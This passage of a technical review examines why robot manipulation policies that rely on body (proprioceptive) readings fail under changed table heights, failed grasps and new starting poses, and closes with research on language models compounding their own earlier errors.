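Zhao and colleagues' results conflict with the kitchen study less than they appear to. In familiar layouts, body readings made almost no difference. With the table at 80 cm, the policy succeeded in every trial with or without them. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms, π0 succeeded in 93.8% of trials with body readings and 94.5% without. Body readings made a large difference only when the table or the objects moved outside the training range, which the kitchen study didn't test. They can therefore help slightly in a familiar kitchen and still cause complete failure at a new table height.

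Lu and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the kitchen study, because they found harm even when the objects stayed within the familiar range. This may be because most of their policies had little or no pretraining. A matched comparison in *GeoProp* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives this idea some support. For diffusion policies, average success was 66.8% with body readings and 68.1% without. With a different image network, the figures were 62.0% and 62.3%. For the pretrained π0, average success was 64.0% with body readings and 61.7% without. The differences are small, though, and the π0 figures come from only 175 trials each.

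Pretraining can't fully explain why the results differ. Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned Octo, a pretrained robot policy, on four tasks. Its average success was 83% with images only and 73% with body readings added. GAP raised success with body readings to 90%. The policies in their main experiments also received five successive observations, which could allow copycat behaviour, but eight successive readings helped in the kitchen study. The available experiments don't show which difference between the studies matters most.

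Some policies depend heavily on body readings, even in familiar layouts. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) tested a small policy on the four groups of LIBERO tasks. Without body readings, success rates fell from 85–99.6% to 2–44%. Yet the policy still predicted the recorded movements about as accurately as before so, as with the driving planners, a good score on recordings did not reveal poor control.

The paper then restarted the simulator from moments just before a grasp in runs that had failed. The policy with body readings succeeded from 94% of these restarts, and the policy without them from 6%. Success was therefore still possible from most of these positions, and the second policy usually failed because it lacked the readings. A large pretrained model such as π0 may be better at working out the arm's position from images, which would explain why Zhao and colleagues could remove the readings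 on the same benchmark without lowering performance.

LIBERO is also a weak test of whether a policy uses its cameras. With its images removed, the small policy still succeeded in 96% of trials in the group where the target object changes but the layout does not, using its body readings and the instruction.

### Moving the table in simulation

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, give reason to doubt that body readings always cause failure at new heights. They raised or lowered the table by 1 to 10 cm in simulation. A version of π0 trained on LIBERO still succeeded in at least 80% of trials when the table was 7 cm higher or lower. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues' π0 failed every trial with the table 8 cm lower.

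The LIBERO-trained version made little use of its body readings. When Cui and colleagues added random errors to the reported gripper position, the policy's success barely changed. The difference may come from the training data. Zhao and colleagues trained on a single task with a fixed table and holder, where gripper height predicts the next movement very well. LIBERO contains many tasks, so height is probably less predictive there. Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that body readings inherently limit a policy therefore seems too strong.

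Results from other models in the same benchmark support the advice about actions and cameras. X-VLA, which outputs absolute gripper positions, averaged 56% success across the changes in table height, compared with 86% for π0. NORA, which receives neither body readings nor wrist-camera images, averaged 58%. Removing the readings evidently doesn't help much without a wrist camera. These models also differ in their training and design, so the comparison is only suggestive.

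How much a model appears to depend on its body readings also varies with the test. Cui and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, performed as well as usual on one group of LIBERO tasks when its readings were completely corrupted. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the same model kept only 7% of its normal success rate in their most severe test with missing readings. The two teams ran the models with different software and disrupted the readings in different ways, so the figures don't measure the same thing.

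### Measuring from the start of the episode

A robot can also keep its body readings but measure them from a more useful starting point. Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Absolute State Fails* with a robot that stands bottles upright on the shelves of a mock convenience store. Its arm moves sideways and vertically on two rails, so the same movement produces different rail readings at every shelf.

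They compared three ways of describing the position on the rails:

- **Absolute.** The policy receives the rail position itself and outputs a target position on the rail.
- **Relative to the episode's start.** The program subtracts the starting position s₀ from every later reading and action, so that s′ₜ = sₜ − s₀ and a′ₜ = aₜ − s₀.
- **No rail reading.** The policy receives no rail position and outputs each short sequence of movements relative to where the arm is at that moment.

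Suppose the arm starts at 120 cm for one shelf and 160 cm for another, and moves down 8 cm each time. The absolute readings go from 120 to 112 and from 160 to 152. The relative readings go from 0 to −8 in both cases, so a demonstration at one shelf also teaches the policy about the other.

The policies learned from 2,500 demonstrations, about 70 hours of data. Alvarez and colleagues scored each trial from 0 to 4, with points for grasping the bottle, turning it upright, resting it on the shelf and releasing it without a fall.

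| Rail position | Success, familiar positions | Success, new positions | Average score, familiar | Average score, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 5% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Relative to the episode's start | 50% | 25% | 3.30 | 2.94 |
| No rail reading | 20% | 20% | 2.25 | 2.56 |

The absolute policy completed the task only once in the familiar positions, even though the demonstrations covered many shelves. In new positions, it moved so dangerously that the researchers stopped the test and scored it zero. As with Zhao and colleagues' demonstrations at ten table heights, variety alone didn't teach the policy to handle absolute positions well.

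The policy with the relative reading did best overall, but its success rate fell by half in new positions, where the policy with no rail reading did not get worse. Alvarez and colleagues see this as a compromise between precision and robustness. The relative policy still has information about how far the arm has moved, which probably helps in the precise stages of the task. That information could also become a shortcut if the bottle were always the same distance from the starting point, since the policy could then learn to move that distance without using vision.

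The experiment changed how both the actions and the readings were described, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Only the rail positions were relative, and the arm's other joints kept their absolute angles. Alvarez and colleagues warn that subtracting the starting position may not work for joints that turn. The shoulder example suggests this is because the same change in angle moves the hand differently from different starting postures.

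*GeoProp* keeps the absolute position but links it to the image. It calculates where the gripper appears in the camera's view and gives the policy the visual features at that point. It also estimates where the gripper will be a moment later and adds the features from there. This raised the diffusion policies' average success from 66.8% to 75.3% with one image network and from 62.0% to 71.0% with the other. It also worked better than removing the readings. The method requires an accurate record of the camera's position relative to the robot.

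## A gripper that closes on nothing and carries on

A robot trained at one table height can use its gripper reading to infer where the table is. A policy that relies on body readings can also misjudge how far a task has progressed. In a successful demonstration, the gripper closes, the arm lifts and the object comes with it. A policy trained only on such demonstrations can learn to start carrying as soon as the gripper closes, even if it's empty.

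Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReViP*, call this failure false completion and define it by two conditions. The policy behaves as if it has finished, and the camera images show that the goal is unmet. In symbols,

false completion = [d = 1 and G(I) = 0],

where d is 1 if the policy behaves as if it has finished, and G(I) is 1 if the images I show that the goal is met. The policy doesn't have to announce anything. It counts as finished when its actions stop changing. Li and colleagues also use the term for a robot that is still moving towards the goal with an empty gripper.

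The definition describes only the behavior, which many faults could cause. Li and colleagues attribute it to policies that rely too much on body readings and too little on the cameras.

### Closing the gripper early

The researchers tested this on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup. They closed the gripper too early, so the body readings indicated a grasp while the cup was still on the table. They then repeated the test with every body reading set to zero.

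| Body readings | Went on to the goal | Returned to the cup | Success in normal trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 70% |
| Set to zero | 17 of 50 | 33 of 50 | 40% |

The 46 trials show that the policy usually carried on despite a visible failure, but they don't show why. The drop from 46 to 17 is much better evidence about the cause, because the researchers changed only the body readings and the drop is far too large to be chance. So in most trials, the body readings helped send the arm to the goal.

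The 17 remaining trials need another explanation. One possibility is that the wrist camera still showed the closed gripper, so the policy could get that information even after the reading was removed.

The fall in normal success from 70% to 40% suggests that the policy also needs its body readings to do the task properly. Li and colleagues conclude that a remedy should keep the readings and give vision more influence.

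However, a reading of zero may still represent a particular joint angle or the average posture in the demonstrations, depending on how the software scales the numbers. The demonstrations presumably never included an arm moving across the camera images while every reading stayed at zero, so some of the drop in success may come from the unfamiliar input.

Zhao and colleagues, who ran the simulated kitchen study, avoided this problem by comparing separately trained models. Their model trained without body readings did only slightly worse than those trained with them. But the small policy in *Let It Be Simple* lost far more, so some of the 30-point drop may reflect a real need for the readings. Zeroing also did much less damage in simulation, where it lowered π0's average success on the LIBERO tasks from 94.2% to 90.5%.

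The same doubt applies to the 33 trials in which the arm returned to the cup. If zero means "open" for the gripper, the policy received a false sign that it had not yet grasped anything. It might then have returned to the cup without using its cameras any better. The experiment shows that body readings strongly influence the policy's next action, but it is weaker evidence that the policy switches to relying on vision without them.

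### Signs of failure in the body readings

Wu, Guan and Yang (2026), in *ACiT*, take nearly the opposite view, calling a failed grasp "a proprioceptive event" because the gripper closes to its limit and the arm doesn't take the expected load. They argue that vision can be misleading because the object is still in the workspace and has only moved a little. *RoboHarness-RL* (2026) also uses gripper closure to classify failed trials, counting an object as held if the gripper closes on it without closing fully.

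Li and colleagues' robot reported six joint positions and one number for the gripper. If the gripper closed fully in their test, that last number was evidence that the grasp had failed.

Demonstrations may not teach a policy to tell a held object from an empty grip, even when the gripper's width readings differ between the two. Suppose the gripper is open at 10 cm and stops at 7 cm when it holds a cup. Every demonstration then pairs 10 cm with approaching and 7 cm with carrying. A gripper that closes on nothing reaches 0 cm, which never appears in the demonstrations. Since 0 cm is even further from 10 cm than 7 cm is, the policy will probably carry on as if it held the cup.

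Wu and colleagues' policy, ACiT, gives body readings a larger role. It first processes each joint's recent history, then uses the joints to look up relevant parts of the image. In one recorded trial, the robot missed a cube, backed off and picked it up on the second attempt. In the trials the researchers inspected, the comparison policies stayed where they had failed and kept searching. This is a different fault from carrying on to the goal after a miss, and a few inspected trials are weak evidence of how often either happens.

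Peng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *FoRe*, suggest two possible reasons why a policy carries on after a failed grasp. It may rely too much on body readings, as Li and colleagues propose. It may also have few examples of what to do after a miss, because demonstrations mostly show uninterrupted success, so it might detect the failure and still have no useful response.

The early-closed gripper test is some evidence that a lack of retries is not the only cause. The same trained policy returned to the cup in 33 trials once its readings were zero, so it could at least go back. Returning may be much like an ordinary first approach for a policy that no longer receives a sign that it has grasped the cup.

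### Eight tasks with something changed

To compare policies, Li and colleagues built a benchmark of eight simulated tasks based on LIBERO. The instruction stays the same, but the scene changes in one of three ways:

- **Dropped object (five tasks).** Once the policy has held the gripper closed for a set time, the simulator forces it open. The object falls, and the robot must find it and pick it up again. It gets 30 to 50 extra time steps to do so.
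- **Swapped distractor (two tasks).** A block of butter and a piece of cream cheese exchange places, and the robot must put the one named in the instruction into a basket.
- **Changed layout (one task).** A bowl and the plate it belongs on are both in new positions.

The drops most resemble the early-closed gripper test. After a drop, the arm is still in a carrying posture, so a policy that relies on posture might continue to the basket. But the benchmark scores only whether the robot finishes the task in time, so a robot that ignores the drop gets the same score as one that turns back at once but fails the second grasp.

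Differences between the drop tasks suggest that such fumbles matter. π0 succeeded in 78% of trials with the cream cheese and 24% with the butter. Both are small objects that go in the same basket, so reliance on posture alone wouldn't obviously produce such a large gap. One object may be harder to find or grasp after it falls.

The swaps and the new layout provide much weaker evidence about body readings. Li and colleagues say in one place that the swap happens after an initial movement and in another that it happens at the start of the trial. If it happens at the start, the robot hasn't yet completed any step that its readings could misrepresent. A robot that reaches for the wrong item may have memorised where the right one used to be, or it may confuse the two packages. If it then puts the wrong item in the basket and stops, it meets both conditions for false completion, but its body readings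 needn't be the cause.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) gives some support to the idea that policies memorise locations. Across six VLA designs, it found that the visual scene determined which movement routine the policy selected and that these routines were tied to particular coordinates. Such a policy could go to an object's old position because of what its cameras show.

A policy can also fail the benchmark without receiving body readings. The standard version of OpenVLA, an earlier VLA, receives only an image and an instruction, and it had the lowest score, 10%. A low score alone therefore isn't enough to identify body readings as the cause. But OpenVLA is also weaker on the ordinary LIBERO tasks, so its result doesn't show that body readings are harmless.

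### A second model describes the scene

Li and colleagues' remedy, ReViP, adds a separate vision-language model, called the observer, to π0. The observer receives the instruction and an image from a camera that views the whole scene. It lists what is visible and describes the current stage of the task. After a drop, for example, it might report that the robot isn't holding the cream cheese and that the next step is to locate it.

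The program converts the observer's internal representation of this description into a list of numbers, z. A small network then uses z to calculate a scale γ and a shift β for each of π0's image and language features, P. The adjusted features are

P′ = P + α(γP + β),

where α is a learned number that sets the overall strength of the adjustment. If a feature has the value 2, α is 1, γ is 0.5 and β is 0.1, its new value is 2 + (1 + 0.1) = 3.1. With γ at −0.5, it would be 1.1. The observer can therefore strengthen features that matter at the current stage and weaken others. The body readings enter afterwards, unchanged.

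Before training, the observer describes the scene at every step of the demonstrations, so the policy can learn which movements go with which descriptions. While the robot runs, the observer produces new descriptions as the scene changes. This probably helps after a drop because "locating the cream cheese" also fits the start of a demonstration. The description can then prompt the policy to approach the object, even though the arm is in a carrying posture.

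The average success rates were:

| Change to the scene | π0 | π0-Fast | ReViP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped object | 37.6% | 36.8% | 65.2% |
| Swapped distractor | 15% | 40% | 39% |
| Changed layout | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| All eight tasks | 36% | 44% | 62% |

π0-Fast is a version of π0 that generates its movements as a sequence of tokens. It has no observer, yet it did about as well as ReViP on the swaps and the new layout. ReViP's advantage over it comes almost entirely from the drops. Even there, π0-Fast did better in one of the five tasks, where a bowl falls inside a cabinet (58% against 42%).

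ReViP also did better than π0 on a real robot when the researchers made the gripper release a cup while carrying it to a box. In one set of trials, ReViP completed the task four times out of ten, compared with once for π0. In another set, with a different background and wrist camera, ReViP succeeded eight times and π0 four times.

### How much the observer could explain

Li and colleagues attribute these gains to a better balance between vision and body readings. But ReViP also has a second model that recognises objects and tracks the task. That extra information could help any policy, including one that doesn't rely too heavily on its body readings.

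The swap results suggest this. ReViP raised π0's success on the swaps from 15% to 39%, although body readings are not an obvious cause of those failures. On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, which have no deliberately introduced problems, it raised average success from 94.2% to 96.7%.

With the feature adjustment switched off, success on the drops was 38.6%, almost the same as for π0 alone, so the adjustment is necessary for the gain. But the observer's description reaches the policy only through the adjustment, so the entire gain could in principle come from that extra information rather than from a better balance. A fairer comparison would add the same description to π0's instruction as ordinary text.

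The observer doesn't have to be very large. Li and colleagues' main version, with 72 billion parameters, scored 62% on the benchmark, and a version with 3 billion scored 59%. The smaller model may be good enough to detect that an object is on the table.

A better policy can also recover from more drops without an observer. π0.5, the successor to π0, succeeded in 54.4% of the drop trials on its own and 68.2% with ReViP's additions. Replacing π0 with π0.5 raised the success rate by 16.8 points, while adding the observer to π0 raised it by 27.6.

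### Retrying when the force disappears

Peng and colleagues' remedy, FoRe, uses force measurements to detect an empty gripper. It divides each demonstration into approaching and carrying, then trains a separate policy for each stage. A simple controller chooses which policy to run. If the grasp command is on but the measured force falls to almost nothing during carrying, the controller switches to a third policy, which retries the grasp.

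This third policy starts as a copy of the approach policy and is trained further in simulation. The simulator puts the arm in a posture from early in the carrying stage but leaves the object on the table, much as in the early-closed gripper test. The policy makes several attempts from the same position. An attempt scores 1 if the object stays in the gripper during a test lift and 0 if it doesn't. Training subtracts the group's average from each score. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.

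FoRe raised π0.5's success rate from 92.1% to 98.3% on the ordinary LIBERO tasks and from 85.9% to 92.4% on 22 tasks with a suction gripper. The average gain on real robots was 21.7 points.

Like the arm's posture, the force measurement is a reading of the robot's own body, but it is more useful here because it depends on whether the gripper is holding anything. FoRe's controller stops posture alone from starting the carrying stage, and its third policy supplies the missing practice at retrying. FoRe therefore addresses both causes that Peng and colleagues suggest, so its overall gains don't show which matters more.

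## A humanoid that picks its hand from its starting pose

A robot's posture can affect whether it carries on after a missed grasp, and on a robot with two arms, the starting posture can also affect which hand the policy uses. Jung and Park (2026) studied this in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, using a simulated Unitree G1, a human-shaped robot that had to pick up an apple on its left or right and put it on a plate.

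The policies were fine-tuned versions of GR00T N1.5, a VLA from NVIDIA. In the first set of 306 demonstrations, the robot started in one of two poses. Operators used one pose when the apple was on the left or in the centre, and the other when it was on the right or in the centre. A policy could therefore use the robot's starting pose to tell whether an apple was on the left or the right, without looking for it. In early trials, Jung and Park found that the policy tended to do this.

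### Measuring a preference for one hand

Jung and Park measure the preference from the movements that the policy commands in the first 120 time steps. For each joint, they subtract the current angle q from the target angle a, then divide by σ, a measure of how much that joint's commands usually vary. The amount of movement in an arm with seven joints is

M = √[(1/7) Σ ((a − q)/σ)²].

They do the same for the seven joints of the hand, add the result with a weight, and average over the 120 steps. This gives an activity level for the right side, A_R, and one for the left, A_L. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the HandPriorScore is

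H = (A_R − A_L) / (A_R + A_L).

The score runs from −1, when only the left side moves, to +1, when only the right side does. If the right side's activity is 3 and the left's is 1, the score is 0.5.

A positive score is correct when the apple is on the right, so a single score can't reveal a bias. Jung and Park therefore average the scores separately for apples on the left (μ_left) and on the right (μ_right), and combine the averages in two ways:

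bias = (μ_left + μ_right) / 2

response = (μ_right − μ_left) / 2

Suppose, for example, that the average score is +0.3 with the apple on the left and +0.4 with it on the right. The bias is +0.35 and the response is only +0.05, so the policy favours the right hand almost regardless of where the apple is. A policy with averages of −0.4 and +0.4 would have no bias and a response of +0.4.

The score measures how much each side moves, which doesn't always show which hand the policy has chosen. A right arm that starts in an awkward position may have to move a long way even if the left hand is reaching for the apple. Counting how often each hand reaches for the apple avoids this problem, and the most informative experiment does this.

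### Exchanging two joints

Of 17 starting poses, one stood out because the humanoid strongly favoured its right hand and responded only weakly to the apple's position. This "default" pose came from a single demonstration in the first dataset, in which the apple was on the right. A similar pose, the average of all the starting poses for apples on the right, didn't produce the bias.

The two poses differed mainly in the fourth and sixth of the right arm's seven joints. The differences were 1.27 and 1.39, or about 73 and 80 degrees if the figures are in radians. No other joint in that arm differed by more than 0.39. Jung and Park exchanged the two joint values between the poses and left every other joint alone. As a control, they exchanged the first and seventh joints. With the apple on the left, the robot reached for it with the right hand this often:

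| Starting pose | Joints exchanged | Wrong-hand attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Default | None | 7 of 8 |
| Default | Fourth | 3 of 10 |
| Default | Fourth and sixth | 0 of 4 |
| Default | First and seventh (control) | 9 of 9 |
| Average | None | 0 of 12 |
| Average | Fourth and sixth | 7 of 7 |
| Average | First and seventh (control) | 0 of 12 |

The counts are small, but the exchange removed the bias in one direction and created it in the other, which would be very unlikely by chance. The posture of the right arm therefore influenced the choice of hand. The control is less convincing than it looks, because the first and seventh joints were so similar in both poses that exchanging them hardly moved the arm. A stricter control would turn two other joints by about 75 degrees.

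Swapping the joints moves the simulated arm, so it changes both the body readings and the camera images. In the pen-holder experiment, the researchers changed only the reported height, which showed that the policy relied on that number. A similar test on the humanoid would give the policy false joint angles without moving the arm.

The bias also doesn't come directly from the first dataset, because Jung and Park ran this test on a policy trained on later recordings. In those recordings, every starting pose appeared with apples on both sides and didn't predict the side. Relying on the pose would not have helped in training, so the bias is not a typical shortcut. The default pose wasn't one of the later training poses, so the policy may simply have extrapolated badly.

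Jung and Park repeated the test on two other policies, whose training had also included recordings from real robots. One of the eight later training poses made these policies use the left hand for apples on the right. Swapping only two joints would have put the arm in an impossible position, so the researchers swapped four joints with the default pose, two in each arm. Wrong-hand attempts fell from 11 of 13 to 1 of 9 for one policy, and from 4 of 14 to 0 of 12 for the other. The second drop could be due to chance. The reverse swap had no effect on one policy (0 of 11 and 0 of 12) and an unclear effect on the other (2 of 7 and 4 of 10).

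### Covering the wrist cameras

Wrist cameras can also reveal the robot's posture. Jung and Park covered one camera at a time with the robot in its default pose. When the apple was on the left, the policy used its right hand in 97.1% of trials with both cameras working, 88.2% with the left one covered and 40.5% with the right one covered.

The right wrist camera therefore contributed a good deal to the bias, but substantial bias remained without it. Covering either camera alone hardly changed the success rate, while covering both cut it to 20%. Jung and Park warn that a covered camera is an unfamiliar input, so these figures don't measure each camera's exact share of the effect.

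Covering the cameras barely affected the policy's target joint angles but had a larger effect on the commanded changes in angle. Jung and Park compared the commands by cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The distance was 0.002–0.008 for the target angles and 0.04–0.16 for the changes in angle.

In a made-up example, two joints are at 100 and 50 degrees. One command turns the first joint to 102 degrees, and another turns the second to 52. The cosine distance between the commands is about 0.0003 if they are written as target angles, (102, 50) and (100, 52), but 1 if they are written as movements, (2, 0) and (0, 2). Anyone checking whether a policy responds to its cameras should therefore first subtract the current posture from the commands, or the posture will hide the response.

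Wrist cameras still helped overall. Policies trained only on the later simulated recordings succeeded in 76.8% of trials across the 17 poses with wrist cameras and 61.5% without. In the default pose, however, adding the cameras raised the bias from +0.12 to +0.25 and lowered success from 85% to 60%.

### Pairing each pose with both sides

For the later recordings, Jung and Park used eight starting poses and collected 19 demonstrations for each combination of pose and apple side. This gave 304 demonstrations, nearly the same number as before. Average success across six test poses rose from 5.8% to 63.3% for policies without wrist cameras, and from 14.2% to 72.5% for policies with them.

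The amount of data can't explain these gains, but the new recordings both covered more poses and removed the link between pose and side. The greater coverage probably accounts for much of the improvement. A policy that chose its hand only from its pose, but could otherwise do the task, would still succeed about half the time. The first policy succeeded only 5.8% of the time, so it must also have had trouble moving from unfamiliar postures. Training on the original two poses, with the apple sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right for each, would show how much removing the link helps on its own.

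Adding demonstrations from starting poses near a weak one also helped. The policy without wrist cameras succeeded in 6 of 20 trials (30%) when it started from a pose in a real robot's recordings. Demonstrations from two poses on either side of that pose raised this to 15 of 20 (75%).

Adding recordings of other tasks made matters worse when they crowded out the apple task. The following policies all worked without wrist cameras:

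| Training recordings | Share from the simulated apple task | Success, 17 poses | Success, default pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated apple task only | 100% | 61.5% | 85% |
| Plus the real apple task | 45% | 62.9% | 30% |
| Plus seven real picking tasks | 9.4% | 40.3% | 20% |
| The same, with simulated data sampled more often | 45.5% | 61.5% | 20% |

The policies in the first and last rows had the same average success, but one succeeded more than four times as often as the other in the default pose. Sampling the simulated data more often made the policy hesitate less between its hands in that pose, but raised its rate of crossing over with the wrong hand from 0% to 58%. Average success over many starting poses can therefore improve while a bias at one pose gets worse.

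These results all come from simulated tests of one task, one robot and one family of policies. A broader test would need tasks in which the best hand depends on the scene. *BiRoAD* (2026) offers eight simulated two-armed tasks of this kind. In one, the instruction stays the same, but the policy must choose which arm opens a refrigerator door and which takes the bottle, based on what each arm can reach.

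### Uneven robot datasets

Large robot datasets can have the same problem as the first apple recordings. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many sources. They found little diversity within each part and little overlap between the parts, which they call fragmentation. A camera angle or background can then reveal which part a recording comes from, and so which task the robot is probably doing. When they asked three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three instead consistently performed a task found only in another part of the collection, picking up a Coke can.

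Xing and colleagues measure the link between a relevant factor u, such as the side the apple is on, and an irrelevant one v, such as the starting pose, by

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

Here H is the entropy of a factor, in bits, and I is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. The result is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each fully determines the other. For two equally large groups of recordings with nothing in common, it becomes

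Ī = 4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropy of both factors within both groups.

Suppose one group has a single pose with the apple on the left, and the other has a different pose with the apple on the right. Neither group has any variety, so C is 0 and Ī is 1. With four poses for the left and four different ones for the right, each group has 2 bits of variety, so C is 4 and Ī falls to 0.5. But a policy can still tell the side from the pose with certainty, and it only has to learn eight poses instead of two. If every pose appears equally often with both sides, Ī is 0 and the pose is useless as a cue.

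Extra variety can therefore make a shortcut harder to learn without removing it, and in one experiment it made generalization worse. Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera viewpoints in a simulated dataset from two to ten, but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero.

Overlap worked much better. On a real robot arm, they fine-tuned π0 on one instruction filmed from one viewpoint and a second instruction filmed from another. The policy succeeded in 20% of trials when they swapped the viewpoints. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised this to 75%. The third object linked the two groups, so the researchers didn't have to record the missing combinations. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint instead raised success to 55%.

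These experiments involve camera viewpoints, and Xing and colleagues leave shortcuts based on body readings to future work. The same reasoning should apply to starting poses, since the measure depends only on how often two factors occur together. A few demonstrations that pair existing poses with new apple positions might therefore help more than adding many new poses.

More recordings of the same kind are unlikely to help much. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) doubled the demonstrations for a real robot, and success rose only from 42% to 48%. It rose to 84% when they changed the data by adding distracting objects to the wrist camera's images, writing more detailed instructions, and including parts of random movements and failed attempts, labelled with what the robot was actually doing. In separate trials, these changes also cut the rate of failures in which the robot carried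 on after closing its gripper on nothing, from 82% to 24%.

### New starting positions in LIBERO-Plus

Many other policies fail when the robot starts in a different posture. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, created 10,030 variations on the LIBERO tasks by changing seven things, such as the lighting, the camera's position and the arm's starting joint angles. The random changes to the joint angles had a size of 0.1 to 0.5, or about 6 to 29 degrees if the unit is radians. In their initial tests, the success rates were:

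| Model | Usual starting posture | Changed starting posture |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 6.6% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 37.2% |
| NORA | 87.9% | 41.1% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 50.3% |

A large drop here doesn't prove that a policy relies on its body readings. NORA receives none, yet its success rate fell by more than half. OpenVLA-OFT fell by 60 points, although Cui and colleagues found that completely false readings didn't hurt its performance on one group of LIBERO tasks. Changing the posture also changes how the arm looks and requires a movement that may not appear in the demonstrations. The benchmark can show that a policy depends on its starting posture, but finding out why takes an experiment such as the joint exchange.

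Newer models do much better when the starting posture changes. *ΔWAM* (2026), which introduces a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change, lists success rates of 96.2% for its own model, 89.7% for X-VLA and 77.5% for π0.5. It also lists 40.8% for a second run of π0, which originally scored 6.0%, so the size of the drop can depend heavily on how a team trains or runs the model.

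X-VLA may have done well because it outputs absolute gripper positions, and the correct position for grasping a bowl is the same wherever the arm starts. Absolute positions are a handicap when the table height changes.

Some recent policies still do poorly when the robot starts in a different posture. The single-arm model in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded in 60.8% of trials with changed starting postures, compared with 94.9% under changed lighting, though the two sets of tests may not be equally difficult. A model in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) lost 36.5 points when the starting posture changed, more than with any other kind of change. In tests reported in *ΔWAM*, π0.5 fell from 78.4% to 27.6% on a benchmark for two-armed robots.

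General variety in the training data seems to help little with changed starting poses. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its success rate with changed camera positions rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with changed starting poses it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The much larger gains in the apple task came from demonstrations that deliberately varied the starting pose.

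Hiding the body readings at random during training is another option when new recordings are too expensive. *SLA* (2026) tested this on 50 two-armed tasks. Average success was 38.1% when training never hid the readings, 79.2% when it hid them a quarter of the time, 53.9% at half, 61.9% at three quarters, and 56.7% when it always hid them. These uneven results suggest that chance differences between training runs played a part, so a quarter may not be the best proportion for other robots.

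## Language models that continue their own mistakes

A language model takes its own earlier text as input, and that input grows with every word it writes, whereas a robot receives its starting pose only once. A mistake in the text remains part of the input for the rest of the conversation. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that such mistakes make further ones more likely, an effect they call self-conditioning.

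A language model learns by predicting the next word of text that people wrote, but in use it must continue its own text, including kinds of errors that were absent from its training data. This is called "exposure bias" and is the same problem as covariate shift. In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues described how hallucinations can snowball, with one false statement leading to others. Sinha and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of text length, since a long text can also make a model less accurate.

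### A running sum

In their task, the model receives a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the result. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the right answer after those two words is 57. The model doesn't need to plan or use outside knowledge, because the user supplies each step and the list stays in the context.

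Suppose a model gets every step right with the same probability p. Its chance of completing t steps without an error is pᵗ, which falls to one half when

t = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

At 99% accuracy per step, this gives about 69 steps. The chance of an unbroken run of 100 steps is 37%.

Sinha and colleagues tested two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with instructions to answer immediately. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce the same figure, so it doesn't prove that the model got worse. Better evidence of a decline is that accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation continued.

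A single early mistake can't explain this decline, because the researchers count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, a model that has reported 60 instead of 57 and must now add −64 gets credit for answering −4.

The individual operations weren't too hard either. Models that only had to look up a word's number, or only had to add two numbers, stayed nearly perfect over long runs.

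### A history with a chosen share of errors

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers are correct, any drop in accuracy since the first turn must come from the length of the text. Any further drop as the share of errors rises comes from the errors themselves.

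The Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, and each increase in the share of errors in the history lowered their accuracy further.

Larger models lost much less accuracy as the history grew longer. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which have more than 200 billion parameters each, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But they too became less accurate as the share of errors in the history grew. Making a model bigger therefore seems to fix the problem with length but not the effect of earlier errors.

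This is strong evidence because the length and format of the history stayed the same and only the errors changed. It also shows that wrong answers placed where a model's own answers would appear are enough to cause the effect, even if the model didn't write them.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

The box game of Ortega and colleagues helps to explain why a model's own text can mislead it. Each box starts with a probability of ½. The expert, who knows where the prize is, opens box 1 with probability 1 if the prize is there and 0 if it isn't. When the model sees the expert open box 1, Bayes' rule therefore gives the probability of a prize there as

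(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

If the model picks box 1 at random and treats the pick as the expert's, it repeats this calculation and becomes certain that it is right. But a random pick is equally likely wherever the prize is, so the correct calculation is

(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

The pick is the model's own intervention, so it doesn't change the odds. The model can learn only from what it finds in the box.

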